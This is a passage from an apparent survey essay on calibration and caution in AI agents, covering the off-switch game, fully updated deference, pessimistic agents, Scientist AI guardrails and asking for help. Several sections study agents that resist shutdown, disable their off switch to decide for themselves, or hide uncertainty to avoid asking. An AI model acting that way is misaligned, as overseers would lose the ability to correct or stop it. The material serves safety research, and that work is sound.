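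Ma and colleagues found that this remedy improved calibration but lowered accuracy, much as the critics of self-correction predicted. They then separated the two goals, using one reward for the reasoning and another for the confidence figure that follows it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose as much as under ordinary GRPO, and ECE fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128. This supports the defenders' claim that better calibration needn't weaken other abilities, at least for one small model on problems with checkable answers. But researchers had to redesign the training to get this result, and the redesign corrects only the confidence the model states. An agent that skips the fare check could keep skipping it while reporting its chances more accurately.

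Training can cause overconfidence even when its only aim is accurate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the actual outcome. Honest forecasts earn the highest expected reward under this scheme. Yet in a simulation with 20 types of question, training with GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available.

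The cause was a single step in which GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast earns 0.06 more than the group's average if the event happens and 0.35 less if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these come to −0.02, so training would favour the honest 80% forecast. But with only two forecasts in the group, dividing by the standard deviation changes the 90% forecast's score to +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its average is now 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training favours it instead.

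Removing the division lowered ECE in the simulation from 0.239 to 0.002. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar effect when they trained a language model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

The accuracy of the models' yes-or-no predictions barely changed, at 75% both times in the simulation and 67% against 68% for the genes, so by that measure the overconfident models were about as capable. They would do far worse at decisions with unequal stakes. Suppose the chances of success for rebooking requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. An agent using the extreme forecasts would attempt every request with a true chance above 50% and lose an average of 1.5 per attempt. A calibrated agent would attempt only those above 90% and gain an average of 0.5 per attempt.

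### Copying people who know more

Developers also train models to imitate human demonstrations, which creates a different problem. The demonstrator asks questions when she doesn't know something, so the model learns to ask as often as she needs to, but it may need to ask more often or less often.

Suppose an experienced travel agent remembers most airlines' fare rules and looks them up for only 10 of every 100 awkward requests. A model trained on her work has learned the rules for only 50 of those requests. It should look up the other 50, but if it imitates her faithfully, it looks up 10 and guesses the remaining 40. It acts on those guesses as confidently as she acts on what she remembers, because in its training examples she always knew the rule when she didn't look it up. The traveller can't tell from the model's behaviour that it is guessing.

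Conversely, a model trained to imitate someone who knows less than it does will ask questions it doesn't need to. The mismatch can also be in skill. If the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and seldom uses a calculator, a model that is bad at mental arithmetic will use one too rarely. Larger models won't necessarily avoid these errors, because imitation rewards matching the human's behaviour regardless of what the model knows. Reinforcement learning can correct them, but only if the reward penalises both needless questions and bad guesses.

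Commercial pressure could add to these technical causes. A well-calibrated system might conclude that its developers can't safely make a more powerful one yet. If they rejected that answer and retrained the system until it agreed to go ahead, they would be training it to be overconfident about the decision that matters most.

### Contests that overconfident players win

Overconfidence might be a flaw that persists in capable agents, but in some evolutionary models it can help an agent succeed.

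In the simplest model, two players can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each player claims if she thinks she is stronger than her rival, and an overconfident player overrates her own strength. Successful players' traits spread through the population. As long as r is large enough relative to c, populations tend to become overconfident, and unbiased players persist only under limited conditions.

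*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) reports a similar result from a simulation of war. The simulation divides a grid of 900 provinces among 50 states. Each state multiplies its own strength by a fixed confidence factor when it judges its chances, but sees its rivals' strength accurately. In every round, each state collects resources from its provinces and attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, if it puts its chance of winning above 50%. True strength determines who is likely to win, and the winner takes a province from the loser.

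Overconfident states came to dominate the simulation, even though the extra wars they started were all against stronger opponents. In one typical run, the surviving states overestimated their strength about fourfold. Johnson and colleagues varied the size of the grid, the number of states and several other settings, and the median survivor was overconfident every time, by an average of about 60%. But states with extremely high confidence did badly.

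The main reason is what they call the lottery effect. States that start more wars are more likely to be destroyed, but also more likely to win several in a row, and each victory brings resources that make the next one easier. Overconfident states also attack weak neighbours more often, so they benefit more often when another state attacks the same victim and splits its defences. The lottery effect resembles the selection that defenders of self-correction see among successful people. Most surviving states are overconfident, but that doesn't mean overconfidence was good for the average overconfident state.

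Both results depend on how much an agent loses when it fails. When Johnson and colleagues made fighting itself use up resources, the survivors' confidence fell as the amount used up rose.

Exposing and punishing bluffs can also reduce overconfidence. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) added bluffing, in which players exaggerate their strength to others. When players only imitated successful neighbours, overconfidence and bluffing both settled at high levels. In a later version of the model, fights revealed players' true strength, and those caught bluffing were punished. With frequent fights and certain punishment, overconfidence almost disappeared. Some of that decline was built into the rules, because punishment reset a player's overconfidence and bluffing to the lowest levels in the population.

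### False beliefs or bolder actions

Calibrated players can also be bold, so these models don't show that false beliefs cause the success. When the rival in the resource contest is certain to claim, a player who also claims gains r − c if she is stronger and loses c if she isn't. By the action threshold formula, she should therefore claim when her chance of being stronger is above c/r.

If the resource is worth 4 and a fight costs 1, the threshold is 25%. A player with a 40% chance of being stronger would gain 0.6 on average by claiming. The unbiased player in the model gets nothing here because she claims only when she thinks she is probably stronger, a threshold of 50%. An overconfident player might claim and gain the 0.6. A calibrated player who used the right threshold would gain it too, and she would also stay out of fights she had only a 10% chance of winning, where claiming loses 0.6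 on average. Overconfidence helps in this case by making up for a threshold that is too high.

The war simulation has the same feature. A state that overestimates its strength fourfold will attack any neighbour less than four times as strong as itself. A calibrated state with a suitably lower threshold would attack the same neighbours. No such state could arise, because Johnson and colleagues gave all the states in a run the same threshold and let only confidence vary. When they raised the shared threshold above 50%, overconfident states did even better, and when they lowered it below 50%, underconfident states won. We would expect this if the bias compensated for a badly placed threshold.

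Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that anything that made states more aggressive might have helped those states. They still think overconfidence is a better way to produce boldness than pure aggression, which ignores the odds, or deliberate risk-seeking, which they say needs more information. The first comparison is fair, but a calibrated state with a low threshold also takes the odds into account. The second is less convincing, at least for their simulation, because every state there already knows its own true strength and its rivals', and the overconfident states just distort one of those figures.

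When other players respond to confidence, someone who sincerely overrates herself may be better at scaring off rivals or attracting allies than someone who is pretending. The war simulation leaves out this effect, since no state in it is fooled by another's confidence. Li and colleagues let players mislead each other, and bluffing always evolved to a higher level than overconfidence, because the display of strength brought the immediate benefit. So calibration puts an agent at a disadvantage mainly where others can tell a bluff from a sincere belief, or where the agent won't bluff because it is honest.

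### Limiting harm without accurate probabilities

An agent can also set its threshold by trial and error. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust an agent's boldness directly from its losses, without asking whether its predictions are calibrated. Boldness is a single number, λ, and after each decision the agent updates it:

new λ = old λ + η(ε − loss)

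The loss is between 0 and 1, ε is the average loss the agent's users will tolerate, and η controls how fast the agent adjusts.

Suppose the overconfident rebooking agent attempts a request when its stated chance of success is above 1 − λ. A failed rebooking counts as a loss of 1, and any other outcome, including declining, counts as 0. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.0005 after each request without a failure and falls by 0.0095 after each failure. One failure therefore cancels the increases from 19 requests without one, which moves the failure rate towards one in 20.

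Adding up the updates shows why this works. The average loss after t decisions equals ε plus the total fall in λ divided by ηt. If λ can't fall below some floor, the second part shrinks towards zero as t grows. Lekeufack and colleagues prove that there is a floor as long as some cautious setting, λ-safe, reliably keeps the average loss at or below ε within K decisions. Their bound is

average loss ≤ ε + [(starting λ − λ-safe)/η + K] / t

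The rebooking agent declines everything when λ is 0.03 or less, so λ-safe is 0.03 and K is 1. If λ starts at 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 3/t. That allows at most 13 failures over 200 requests, compared with the 40 expected when the overconfident agent attempts everything. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the requests.

In one simulation, an agent traded shares using predictions that had a slight tendency to point the wrong way. It still kept its yearly losses to the chosen limit of 25%, though it didn't earn the best returns. In another test, a simulated robot had to cross a busy area using recorded movements of real pedestrians. A bold planner crossed in under 9 seconds but hit someone, and a very cautious one never arrived. A planner that adjusted its caution crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds, but it hit someone when it adjusted too slowly.

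However, a limit on average loss doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the long run, the rebooking agent settles at a 5% failure rate. Attempting only the simple requests would produce failures on 2.5% of all requests, so the agent becomes bolder and also attempts about one awkward request in seven. It then scores about 14 per 200 requests, compared with −200 for attempting everything and 50 for the informed agent. It would reach 50 only if someone had set ε at 0.025, and choosing that value requires knowing the success rates, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

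The method also needs prompt reports of every loss, and it makes the agent cautious only after harm has occurred. Its bound allows a few early failures, so it doesn't protect against a single failure that could be catastrophic. The method therefore shows that an agent can limit routine harm without calibrated beliefs, but it relies on feedback as much as self-correction does. It can't help in the unfamiliar areas where critics most expect capable agents to be wrong.

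### Whether reliability makes calibration less important

An agent that is reliable enough may hardly need to predict when it will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this possibility for a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system. The system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its expected error is small near those points and large in the middle of a long gap. Relying on an answer is worth 1 − (expected error)/q, and declining to use it is worth 0. Here q is the error at which the person would do just as well without the system, and it is lower when the stakes are higher.

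Gans compares a person who relies on every answer with one who sees the expected error for each task and uses the answer only when that error is below q. He calls the second person calibrated, but the advantage comes mostly from discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks have low error. Someone who knew only the average error would be as calibrated as the base-rate agent and no better at choosing tasks.

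The results depend on a single ratio, R, which is q divided by the system's average error. Gans's formulas give these values:

| R | Relying on every answer | Relying selectively | Gain over relying on every answer | Gain over the better of using every answer or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

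Gans proves that the gain over relying on every answer always shrinks as R rises. But most people can choose not to use a system at all, and for them the last column matters more. By that measure, knowing where the system fails is most valuable when R is 1, where relying on every answer would just break even. Its value drops quickly as R rises further. A system four times as reliable as the break-even level makes so few harmful errors that screening them out hardly helps.

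But R falls when the stakes rise. If a system's average error halves but people start using it for tasks where they can tolerate only half as much error, R stays the same, and so does the value of knowing where the system fails. Gans measures that value relative to the benefit of a correct answer, so if the new tasks are also worth more, knowing where the system fails becomes more valuable in absolute terms.

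The traveller's example works the same way. Suppose a better agent succeeds on 99.5% of simple requests and 95% of awkward ones. With a threshold of 0.9, it should attempt them all, so telling them apart doesn't help. If the penalty for failure rises from 9 to 99, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the agent loses an average of 4 on each awkward request it attempts. Telling them apart then matters more than it did for the original agent, which lost only 2.5 on each awkward request it attempted.

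The need for calibration decreases only if reliability grows faster than the stakes. People tend to give more important work to agents they trust more, so the stakes rise as reliability improves. If they base that trust on an overconfident agent's own estimates, they may give it more important work than its reliability justifies.

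## The view that a calibrated agent asks or waits

A calibrated agent has an accurate idea of how often it will be wrong, so many people expect it to check with someone, or wait for more information, before it does anything drastic.

### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, used an argument of this kind against scenarios in which a very intelligent machine, told to make people happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The machine in these scenarios acts as if its conclusions were certain, even when the people who gave the order object. Loosemore called this the doctrine of logical infallibility. An intelligent machine would also know that its knowledge is incomplete and its reasoning sometimes wrong, which contradicts the doctrine, and he thought that a machine with such a contradiction at its core could never become intelligent enough to be a threat. A machine without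 the doctrine would treat an absurd plan, and people's objections to it, as signs that it had made a mistake.

Critics replied that a machine can act on a conclusion without being certain of it. It might account for the risk of a mistake and still judge that acting is better than doing nothing. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that people want what it is planning, and it needs only a 90% chance to act, it will go ahead, knowing that it will be wrong one time in twenty. It could also stop to think or ask for advice, but it has to use the same fallible judgement to decide when to do so.

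Critics also pointed out that being good at finding plans is different from being good at judging whether anyone would want the results. George Dantzig, a pioneer of mathematical optimisation, once had a computer plan a diet for him, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had solved the problem he gave it without estimating how likely he was to have stated it badly.

So besides knowing that it is fallible in general, an agent needs a fairly accurate estimate of how likely this particular plan is to be wrong, and a practical way to check.

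### When asking pays

Suppose the rebooking agent can ask the traveller a question, and her answer will reveal for certain whether the switch would turn out well. Interrupting her lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the switch would turn out well, the agent makes it and gains 1; otherwise, it leaves her booking alone. When the chance of success is p, asking is therefore worth p − 0.2 on average.

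Acting without asking is worth p − 9(1 − p). Asking is better than this when

(1 − p) × 9 > 0.2

The left-hand side is the average loss that the question prevents. The condition holds when p is below about 0.98. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.2, so the agent should ask whenever p is between about 0.2 and 0.98.

| Chance of success | Act now | Ask first | Do nothing | Best choice |
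|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.0 | −0.1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 65% | −2.5 | 0.45 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0 | Act |

Before it could ask, the informed agent attempted the simple requests and declined the awkward ones. Now it asks about both, and its total over the 200 requests rises from 50 to 120. Asking makes the agent more careful with simple requests, but also lets it complete awkward ones it would have declined.

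The overconfident agent from the earlier examples also scores 120. Its estimates of 97% and 91% are too high, but both are below 98%, so it asks about every request. An agent that reports 99% for everything never asks and scores −200. On each awkward request, it loses 2.5 on average when it could have gained 0.45. The option to ask therefore protects a moderately overconfident agent but not an extremely overconfident one.

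In general, if asking a question lowers the payoff by c, the agent should ask when p is between c/G and 1 − c/L. Raising the loss from 9 to 99 moves the top of this range from 0.978 to 0.998, so a calibrated agent asks more often when failure would be worse. But its estimates also have to be more precise. With a loss of 99, it should ask when its chance of success is 99.7% and act when it is 99.9%, and it would need thousands of results to distinguish the two.

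The same calculation applies to waiting. If the agent will find out by noon whether the switch would work, and the delay reduces the payoff by 0.2, it should wait in exactly the cases where it would have asked. In this example, no question or delay is worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by more than 0.9. If the afternoon flight is about to sell out, even a very uncertain agent should decide at once.

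### The off-switch game

An agent with a task has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it couldn't then finish the task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when uncertainty would remove that reason. In their game, a robot wants whatever a human wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being off is worth 0, and waiting doesn't reduce the value of either outcome.

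A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting produces U when U is positive and 0 when it isn't. If E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's best alternative is to act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

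By waiting instead of acting, the robot avoids the harm it would have done when U was negative. By waiting instead of switching itself off, it gains the benefit of every good action that the human allows. The incentive Δ equals the average harm avoided or the average benefit gained, whichever is smaller.

In the rebooking example, the harm avoided averages 9(1 − p) and the benefit averages p. For a simple request, Δ is the smaller of 0.45 and 0.95, which is 0.45. For an awkward request, it is the smaller of 3.15 and 0.65, which is 0.65. Both values exceed 0.2, the penalty for asking a question, so the agent should ask in both cases.

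The robot's incentive to wait is never negative, and it is zero when the robot is certain whether U is positive or negative, because the human then has no mistake to correct. Uncertainty about only the size of U gives the robot no reason to wait, for example when it thinks an action is worth either 1 or 100.

As long as the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly prefers to wait, but the preference can be tiny. A rebooking agent that is 99.99% sure of success has an incentive to wait of only 0.0009, so almost any drawback to waiting would outweigh it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution. If the mean is 1, the incentive is about 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5.

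The result also depends on the human's decision carrying information. If she pressed the switch at random, a robot that waited would get some fraction of E[U], which is never more than it could get by acting or switching itself off, whichever is better.

In the game, acting without waiting counts as bypassing the off switch. A real agent could rebook a flight without asking and still stop if the traveller told it to. The model may therefore be better at predicting when agents will ask permission than when they will resist being switched off.

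### When the human makes mistakes

An agent has less reason to defer when the human might choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler wouldn't know when to press an off switch, so giving the toddler one would be irresponsible.

They model a human who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

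1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

β measures how error-prone the traveller is. When β is close to 0 she is almost always right, and when it is very large she chooses almost at random. If β is 1, she wrongly refuses a switch worth 1 about 27% of the time, but allows one worth −9 only about once in 8,000 times. Waiting for her decision is then worth about 0.73p. For a simple request, that is 0.69, still more than the 0.5 from acting. If the chance of success is 99%, waiting is worth 0.72 and acting is worth 0.90, so the agent should go ahead even though asking carries no penalty.

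When the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive has two parts:

Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

The first part is the robot's benefit from the human not overruling it at random, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second part is what the robot would lose if she overruled its best guess at random. The slope is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises as U rises. If her decisions are unrelated to U, the slope is 0 and the robot never gains by waiting.

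A robot that is certain about U has a σ of 0, so it has nothing to gain from waiting and loses whenever the human wrongly overrules it. This is true even if the robot's certainty is misplaced. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove a similar result for a robot that learns what a human wants from her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. A robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human who sometimes errs. If communicating itself lowers the robot's utility, it doesn't defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it expects to hear only what it already believes.

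Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 of the human's choices, some of them mistaken. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, even with crude approximations, made much better decisions about when to defer. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't build such systems from models that give no measure of uncertainty.

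### Too much uncertainty

These results require the robot to be uncertain, but not necessarily calibrated. An underconfident robot would often defer more than a calibrated one, so a designer might try to make a robot safer by making it less confident than the evidence warrants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. Programming the robot to treat the signal as less reliable than it was strengthened its incentive to wait. But the extra uncertainty reduced the robot's value to customers, which was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian figure.

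The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. Suppose there are ten afternoon flights and the rebooking agent has no idea which one the traveller would like, so it can only propose one at random. She can veto a bad choice, but that doesn't get her onto a good flight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

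Excessive doubt leads to worse results even when the human is perfectly informed. If a request has a 99.5% chance of success, the rebooking agent should attempt it without asking, for an average gain of 0.95. An agent that puts the chance at 90% will ask first, for an average gain of only 0.795. One that puts it at 15% will decide that even asking isn't worthwhile, and the traveller will stay on her evening flight. Calibration helps here by leading the agent to ask about the right requests, which may mean asking less often than an underconfident agent would.

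### When the agent has nothing left to learn

A well-known objection to the off-switch game is that the robot's deference doesn't last. The robot has an incentive to wait only because it might learn something from the human's decision, so the incentive shrinks as the robot learns and disappears once it is sure. Once it has taken account of everything it could learn from the human, it has no reason to let her overrule it. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

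Suppose the rebooking agent keeps asking the traveller whether she would accept a short connection, and she always says yes. If the agent initially treated every approval rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n approvals in a row it estimates the chance of another approval as (n + 1)/(n + 2). With the same gain, loss and penalty for asking as before, it will stop asking after 44 approvals.

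One reply is that the agent is right to stop asking. If its estimate is accurate, another question isn't worth the interruption, and the traveller herself wouldn't want to be asked. Another reply is that the agent nearly always has something left to learn, because people's preferences change and they know things that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what a human wanted might lack some crucial fact and choose an action that the human knew would be disastrous. For example, the traveller may be bringing her elderly father on her next trip, and he can't run between gates.

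These replies are convincing for an agent that allows for such possibilities. But people want an off switch partly in case the agent is wrong in a way it hasn't considered. If the agent's model of the traveller leaves out who is travelling with her, every approval makes it more confident about short connections in general. It then won't ask about a short connection on the trip with her father, which she would have refused. The calculation of Δ can't reveal this problem, because it uses the agent's own beliefs to work out what waiting is worth.

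In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a theoretical agent that would stay cautious even after it had stopped asking for help. The agent considers a list of world models, which may be infinitely long. Each model predicts what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will get, after any series of actions. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step, it does the following:

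1. It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen level, β, such as 95%. It ignores the rest.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of the chosen models predicts. It prefers the plan for which this figure is highest, and that figure is the pessimistic value.
3. It decides whether to hand over to a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. It draws one world model at random, according to the models' probabilities, and draws a model of the mentor's behaviour in the same way. It then works out how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is 0.

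Suppose the rebooking agent has two main models of the afternoon flight and a few others with a combined probability of 3%. It can switch the traveller at once or pay a fee to hold the new seat before cancelling the old one.

| World model | Probability | Reward for switching at once | Reward for holding the seat first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats are plentiful | 80% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Seats are scarce | 17% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

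If β is 95%, the agent uses both models. The worst case is 0.1 for switching at once and 0.6 for holding the seat, so the agent prefers to hold. An agent that maximised its average reward would switch at once, because the two models contribute about 0.74 to the average for switching and 0.66 for holding. The pessimistic agent would also switch at once if β were 75%, because it would then use only the first model. With β at 95%, its pessimistic value is 0.6, so if the mentor would earn 0.9 according to the models it draws, it hands over to the mentor whenever the random margin is below 0.3.

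Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before and that a program of limited complexity could detect. It shows that, for any such event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, although the mentor might. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance or even be able to recognise it.

The proof uses a twin of the true world model that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until the event happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the evidence never lowers the twin's probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin will probably stay among the models the agent uses. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of 0. The agent will choose a different plan or, if every plan has a worst case of 0, hand over to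 the mentor.

The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is 1 in 1,000, β must be 99.999% to keep the chance to 1%. The designers can't calculate the prior without knowing the true world model, so they can't be sure how high β must be. They can improve the odds by letting the mentor take all the actions at first, which should raise the probability of the true model.

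Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this pessimistic agent will do at least as well as its mentor, although extreme pessimism could make an agent useless. If some plausible pair of models implies that the mentor could get much more reward, the agent keeps handing control to the mentor from time to time, and from the results it either learns to do better or rules that pair out. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

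They also prove that the agent's chance of handing over falls towards 0, so it eventually stops asking, much as critics of the off-switch game would expect. But its safety doesn't depend on asking, because the twin model still deters it from causing the event.

This agent is cautious because it chooses its plans by assuming the worst of anything reasonably likely, not because it is calibrated. Its predictions about the course it actually follows do become accurate over time, but a calibrated agent that maximised its average reward would take many risks that this agent refuses. The theorem requires the true world to be on the agent's list with a large enough prior probability.

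Nobody could build the agent as described. A list of models broad enough to include the real world would be far too long for any computer to update, and the agent also has to compare every possible plan under each model it uses. The performance results hold only eventually, with no limit on how long that takes or how many times the agent hands over to its mentor first. The safety theorem also applies to harmless events, so a sufficiently pessimistic rebooking agent would probably never use a new airline until its mentor had done so. Cohen and Hutter offer the design as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

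### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Among other uses, it could serve as a separate guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm. The guardrail would block the action if that chance was above a set threshold, and it could refer unclear cases to people.

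The proposal relies on Bayesian averaging to prevent overconfidence. Like the agent in the chemical-reaction example, the Scientist AI would average the risk over all plausible theories. An ordinary neural network may instead learn only one theory that fits its training data, and miss a danger that an equally good theory implies.

A guardrail could be more cautious still. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives an upper limit on the true chance of harm, which holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. To find it, one calculates the following for every theory and takes the largest result:

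(theory's current probability × chance of harm if it is true) / (δ × prior probability of the true theory)

A theory that has a current probability of 1% and implies a 20% chance of harm adds only 0.2 percentage points to the Bayesian average. But if δ is 0.1 and the true theory had a prior of 0.1, this one theory raises the limit to at least 20%. A guardrail based on the limit would be safer than one based on the average, but would block many more harmless actions.

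Calibration alone wouldn't make a system honest. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2025 proposal that a model trained on human writing can give well-calibrated predictions of what people will write, including their lies and mistakes. Such a model might correctly assign a 95% probability to an airline's website describing a fare as refundable, when the airline refunds only 60% of those fares. The Scientist AI is meant to estimate the probability that the fare is actually refundable. Its designers would label most of its training text as claims that somebody made, so that it has to estimate separately whether each claim is true.

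The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assumes an honest predictor, defined as one that is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. A non-strategic predictor doesn't choose its answers for their effects. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from its prior and its data. It should also show epistemic caution, which means avoiding confidence that the posterior doesn't justify. For a chosen level ρ, it fails if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or makes the corresponding error near 100%. If ρ is 10%, it fails by putting a risk at 4% when the posterior is 12%.

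They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people actually ask it. That assumption leaves little to prove, because a predictor close to the posterior can't be far more confident than the posterior is. The hard problem is to train a system that converges. They also accept that a predictor could remain overconfident on rare questions, and that the posterior itself could be wrong if the data were poor. Overconfidence on rare questions is a particular worry for a guardrail, since few of the actions it checks will be catastrophic.

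In this version, the guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it. It measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. A rise from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, and a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 increases them by 0.69, so doubling a tiny risk counts almost as much as doubling a larger one. A predictor used with this guardrail therefore needs to estimate the ratios between very small probabilities accurately.

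The predictor only supplies a probability, and a rule written by people then blocks the answer or lets it through. Bengio and colleagues assume in this analysis that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate treatment. In this design, better calibration leads to more caution only when the system would otherwise have underestimated the harm.

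### Learning to ask for help

The computer scientist Benjamin Plaut also wants agents to ask for help, but his approach depends less on accurate probabilities. His paper *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* argues that many failures happen when an agent meets a situation unlike those it trained on. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on an empty worktop, and one day there is a vase in the way. Its training gives it no way to know whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant. Plaut wants the robot to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and ask for help.

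Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that an agent can try everything and recover from its mistakes. Plaut's counterexample is an agent with two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to none. Trying either action risks a permanent mistake, but the agent can ask a mentor which to choose. Plaut and his collaborators prove that an agent can learn safely by asking for help, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The agent mostly follows a standard learning method and asks when its situation is too different from anything it has seen. Over time, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both fall towards 0.

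The proof requires what Plaut calls local generalisation, rather than requiring the agent to state calibrated probabilities. Local generalisation means that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, but less reliably as the similarity decreases. The agent must also be able to measure that similarity exactly, which Plaut accepts is unrealistic. For example, a booking page can look the same as hundreds of earlier ones but have an unseen restriction that makes the fare non-refundable.

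A second theorem covers agents with no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows the policy it learned in training or falls back on a safe option worth 0. If it takes the safe option, it doesn't find out what its policy would have earned, so it has to take some risks to learn anything, starting in situations close to its training. This keeps its losses manageable if the policy's reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar, but not if a small, harmless-looking change can turn a good action into a disastrous one.

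Experiments suggest that agents can struggle to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and his collaborators tested an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the aim is to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor and compared several rules for when to do so. Some sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over on randomly chosen levels.

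Two simple rules did best. One handed over control when the agent gave no action a high probability, and the other handed over at random, with a fixed chance at every step. The random rule works because an agent that has missed the coin spends longer in the level, so it is more likely to hand over eventually. This helps only because running to the wall does no damage. If the wrong goal were harmful, the agent might reach it before handing over.

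One objection is that an agent with bad goals could hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees, and says he isn't offering a way to catch such agents once they are in use. He wants developers to train agents from the start to be uncertain about their objective, so that they have a reason to ask about it. The off-switch game relies on the same incentive, and the same objection about agents that have nothing left to learn applies here. Another objection is that people can't answer questions from huge numbers of agents. Plaut replies that in high-stakes work we shouldn't use agents we can't at least partly supervise, though he expects commercial pressure to make some developers use them anyway.

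Plaut's work on language models suggests that an agent could decide when to ask even if its probabilities were inaccurate. He and his collaborators gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer. Models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, but they still tended to assign higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. Plaut describes an imaginary model that always gives 0.9 to its right answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones. A rule to ask for help below 0.85 would catch every mistake. Choosing that cut-off would require a record of the model's past answers, and the cut-off might not hold for new kinds of questions.

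## The view that calibration favours neither action nor inaction

Some people argue that calibration does not generally make agents cautious. It makes the probability right, and the payoffs then determine what to do.

### Errors in both directions

Suppose, as before, that a successful rebooking is worth 1 and a failed one −9, so an agent should act only if its chance of success is above 0.9. Both agents below misjudge their chances, and their estimates fall on the wrong side of this threshold.

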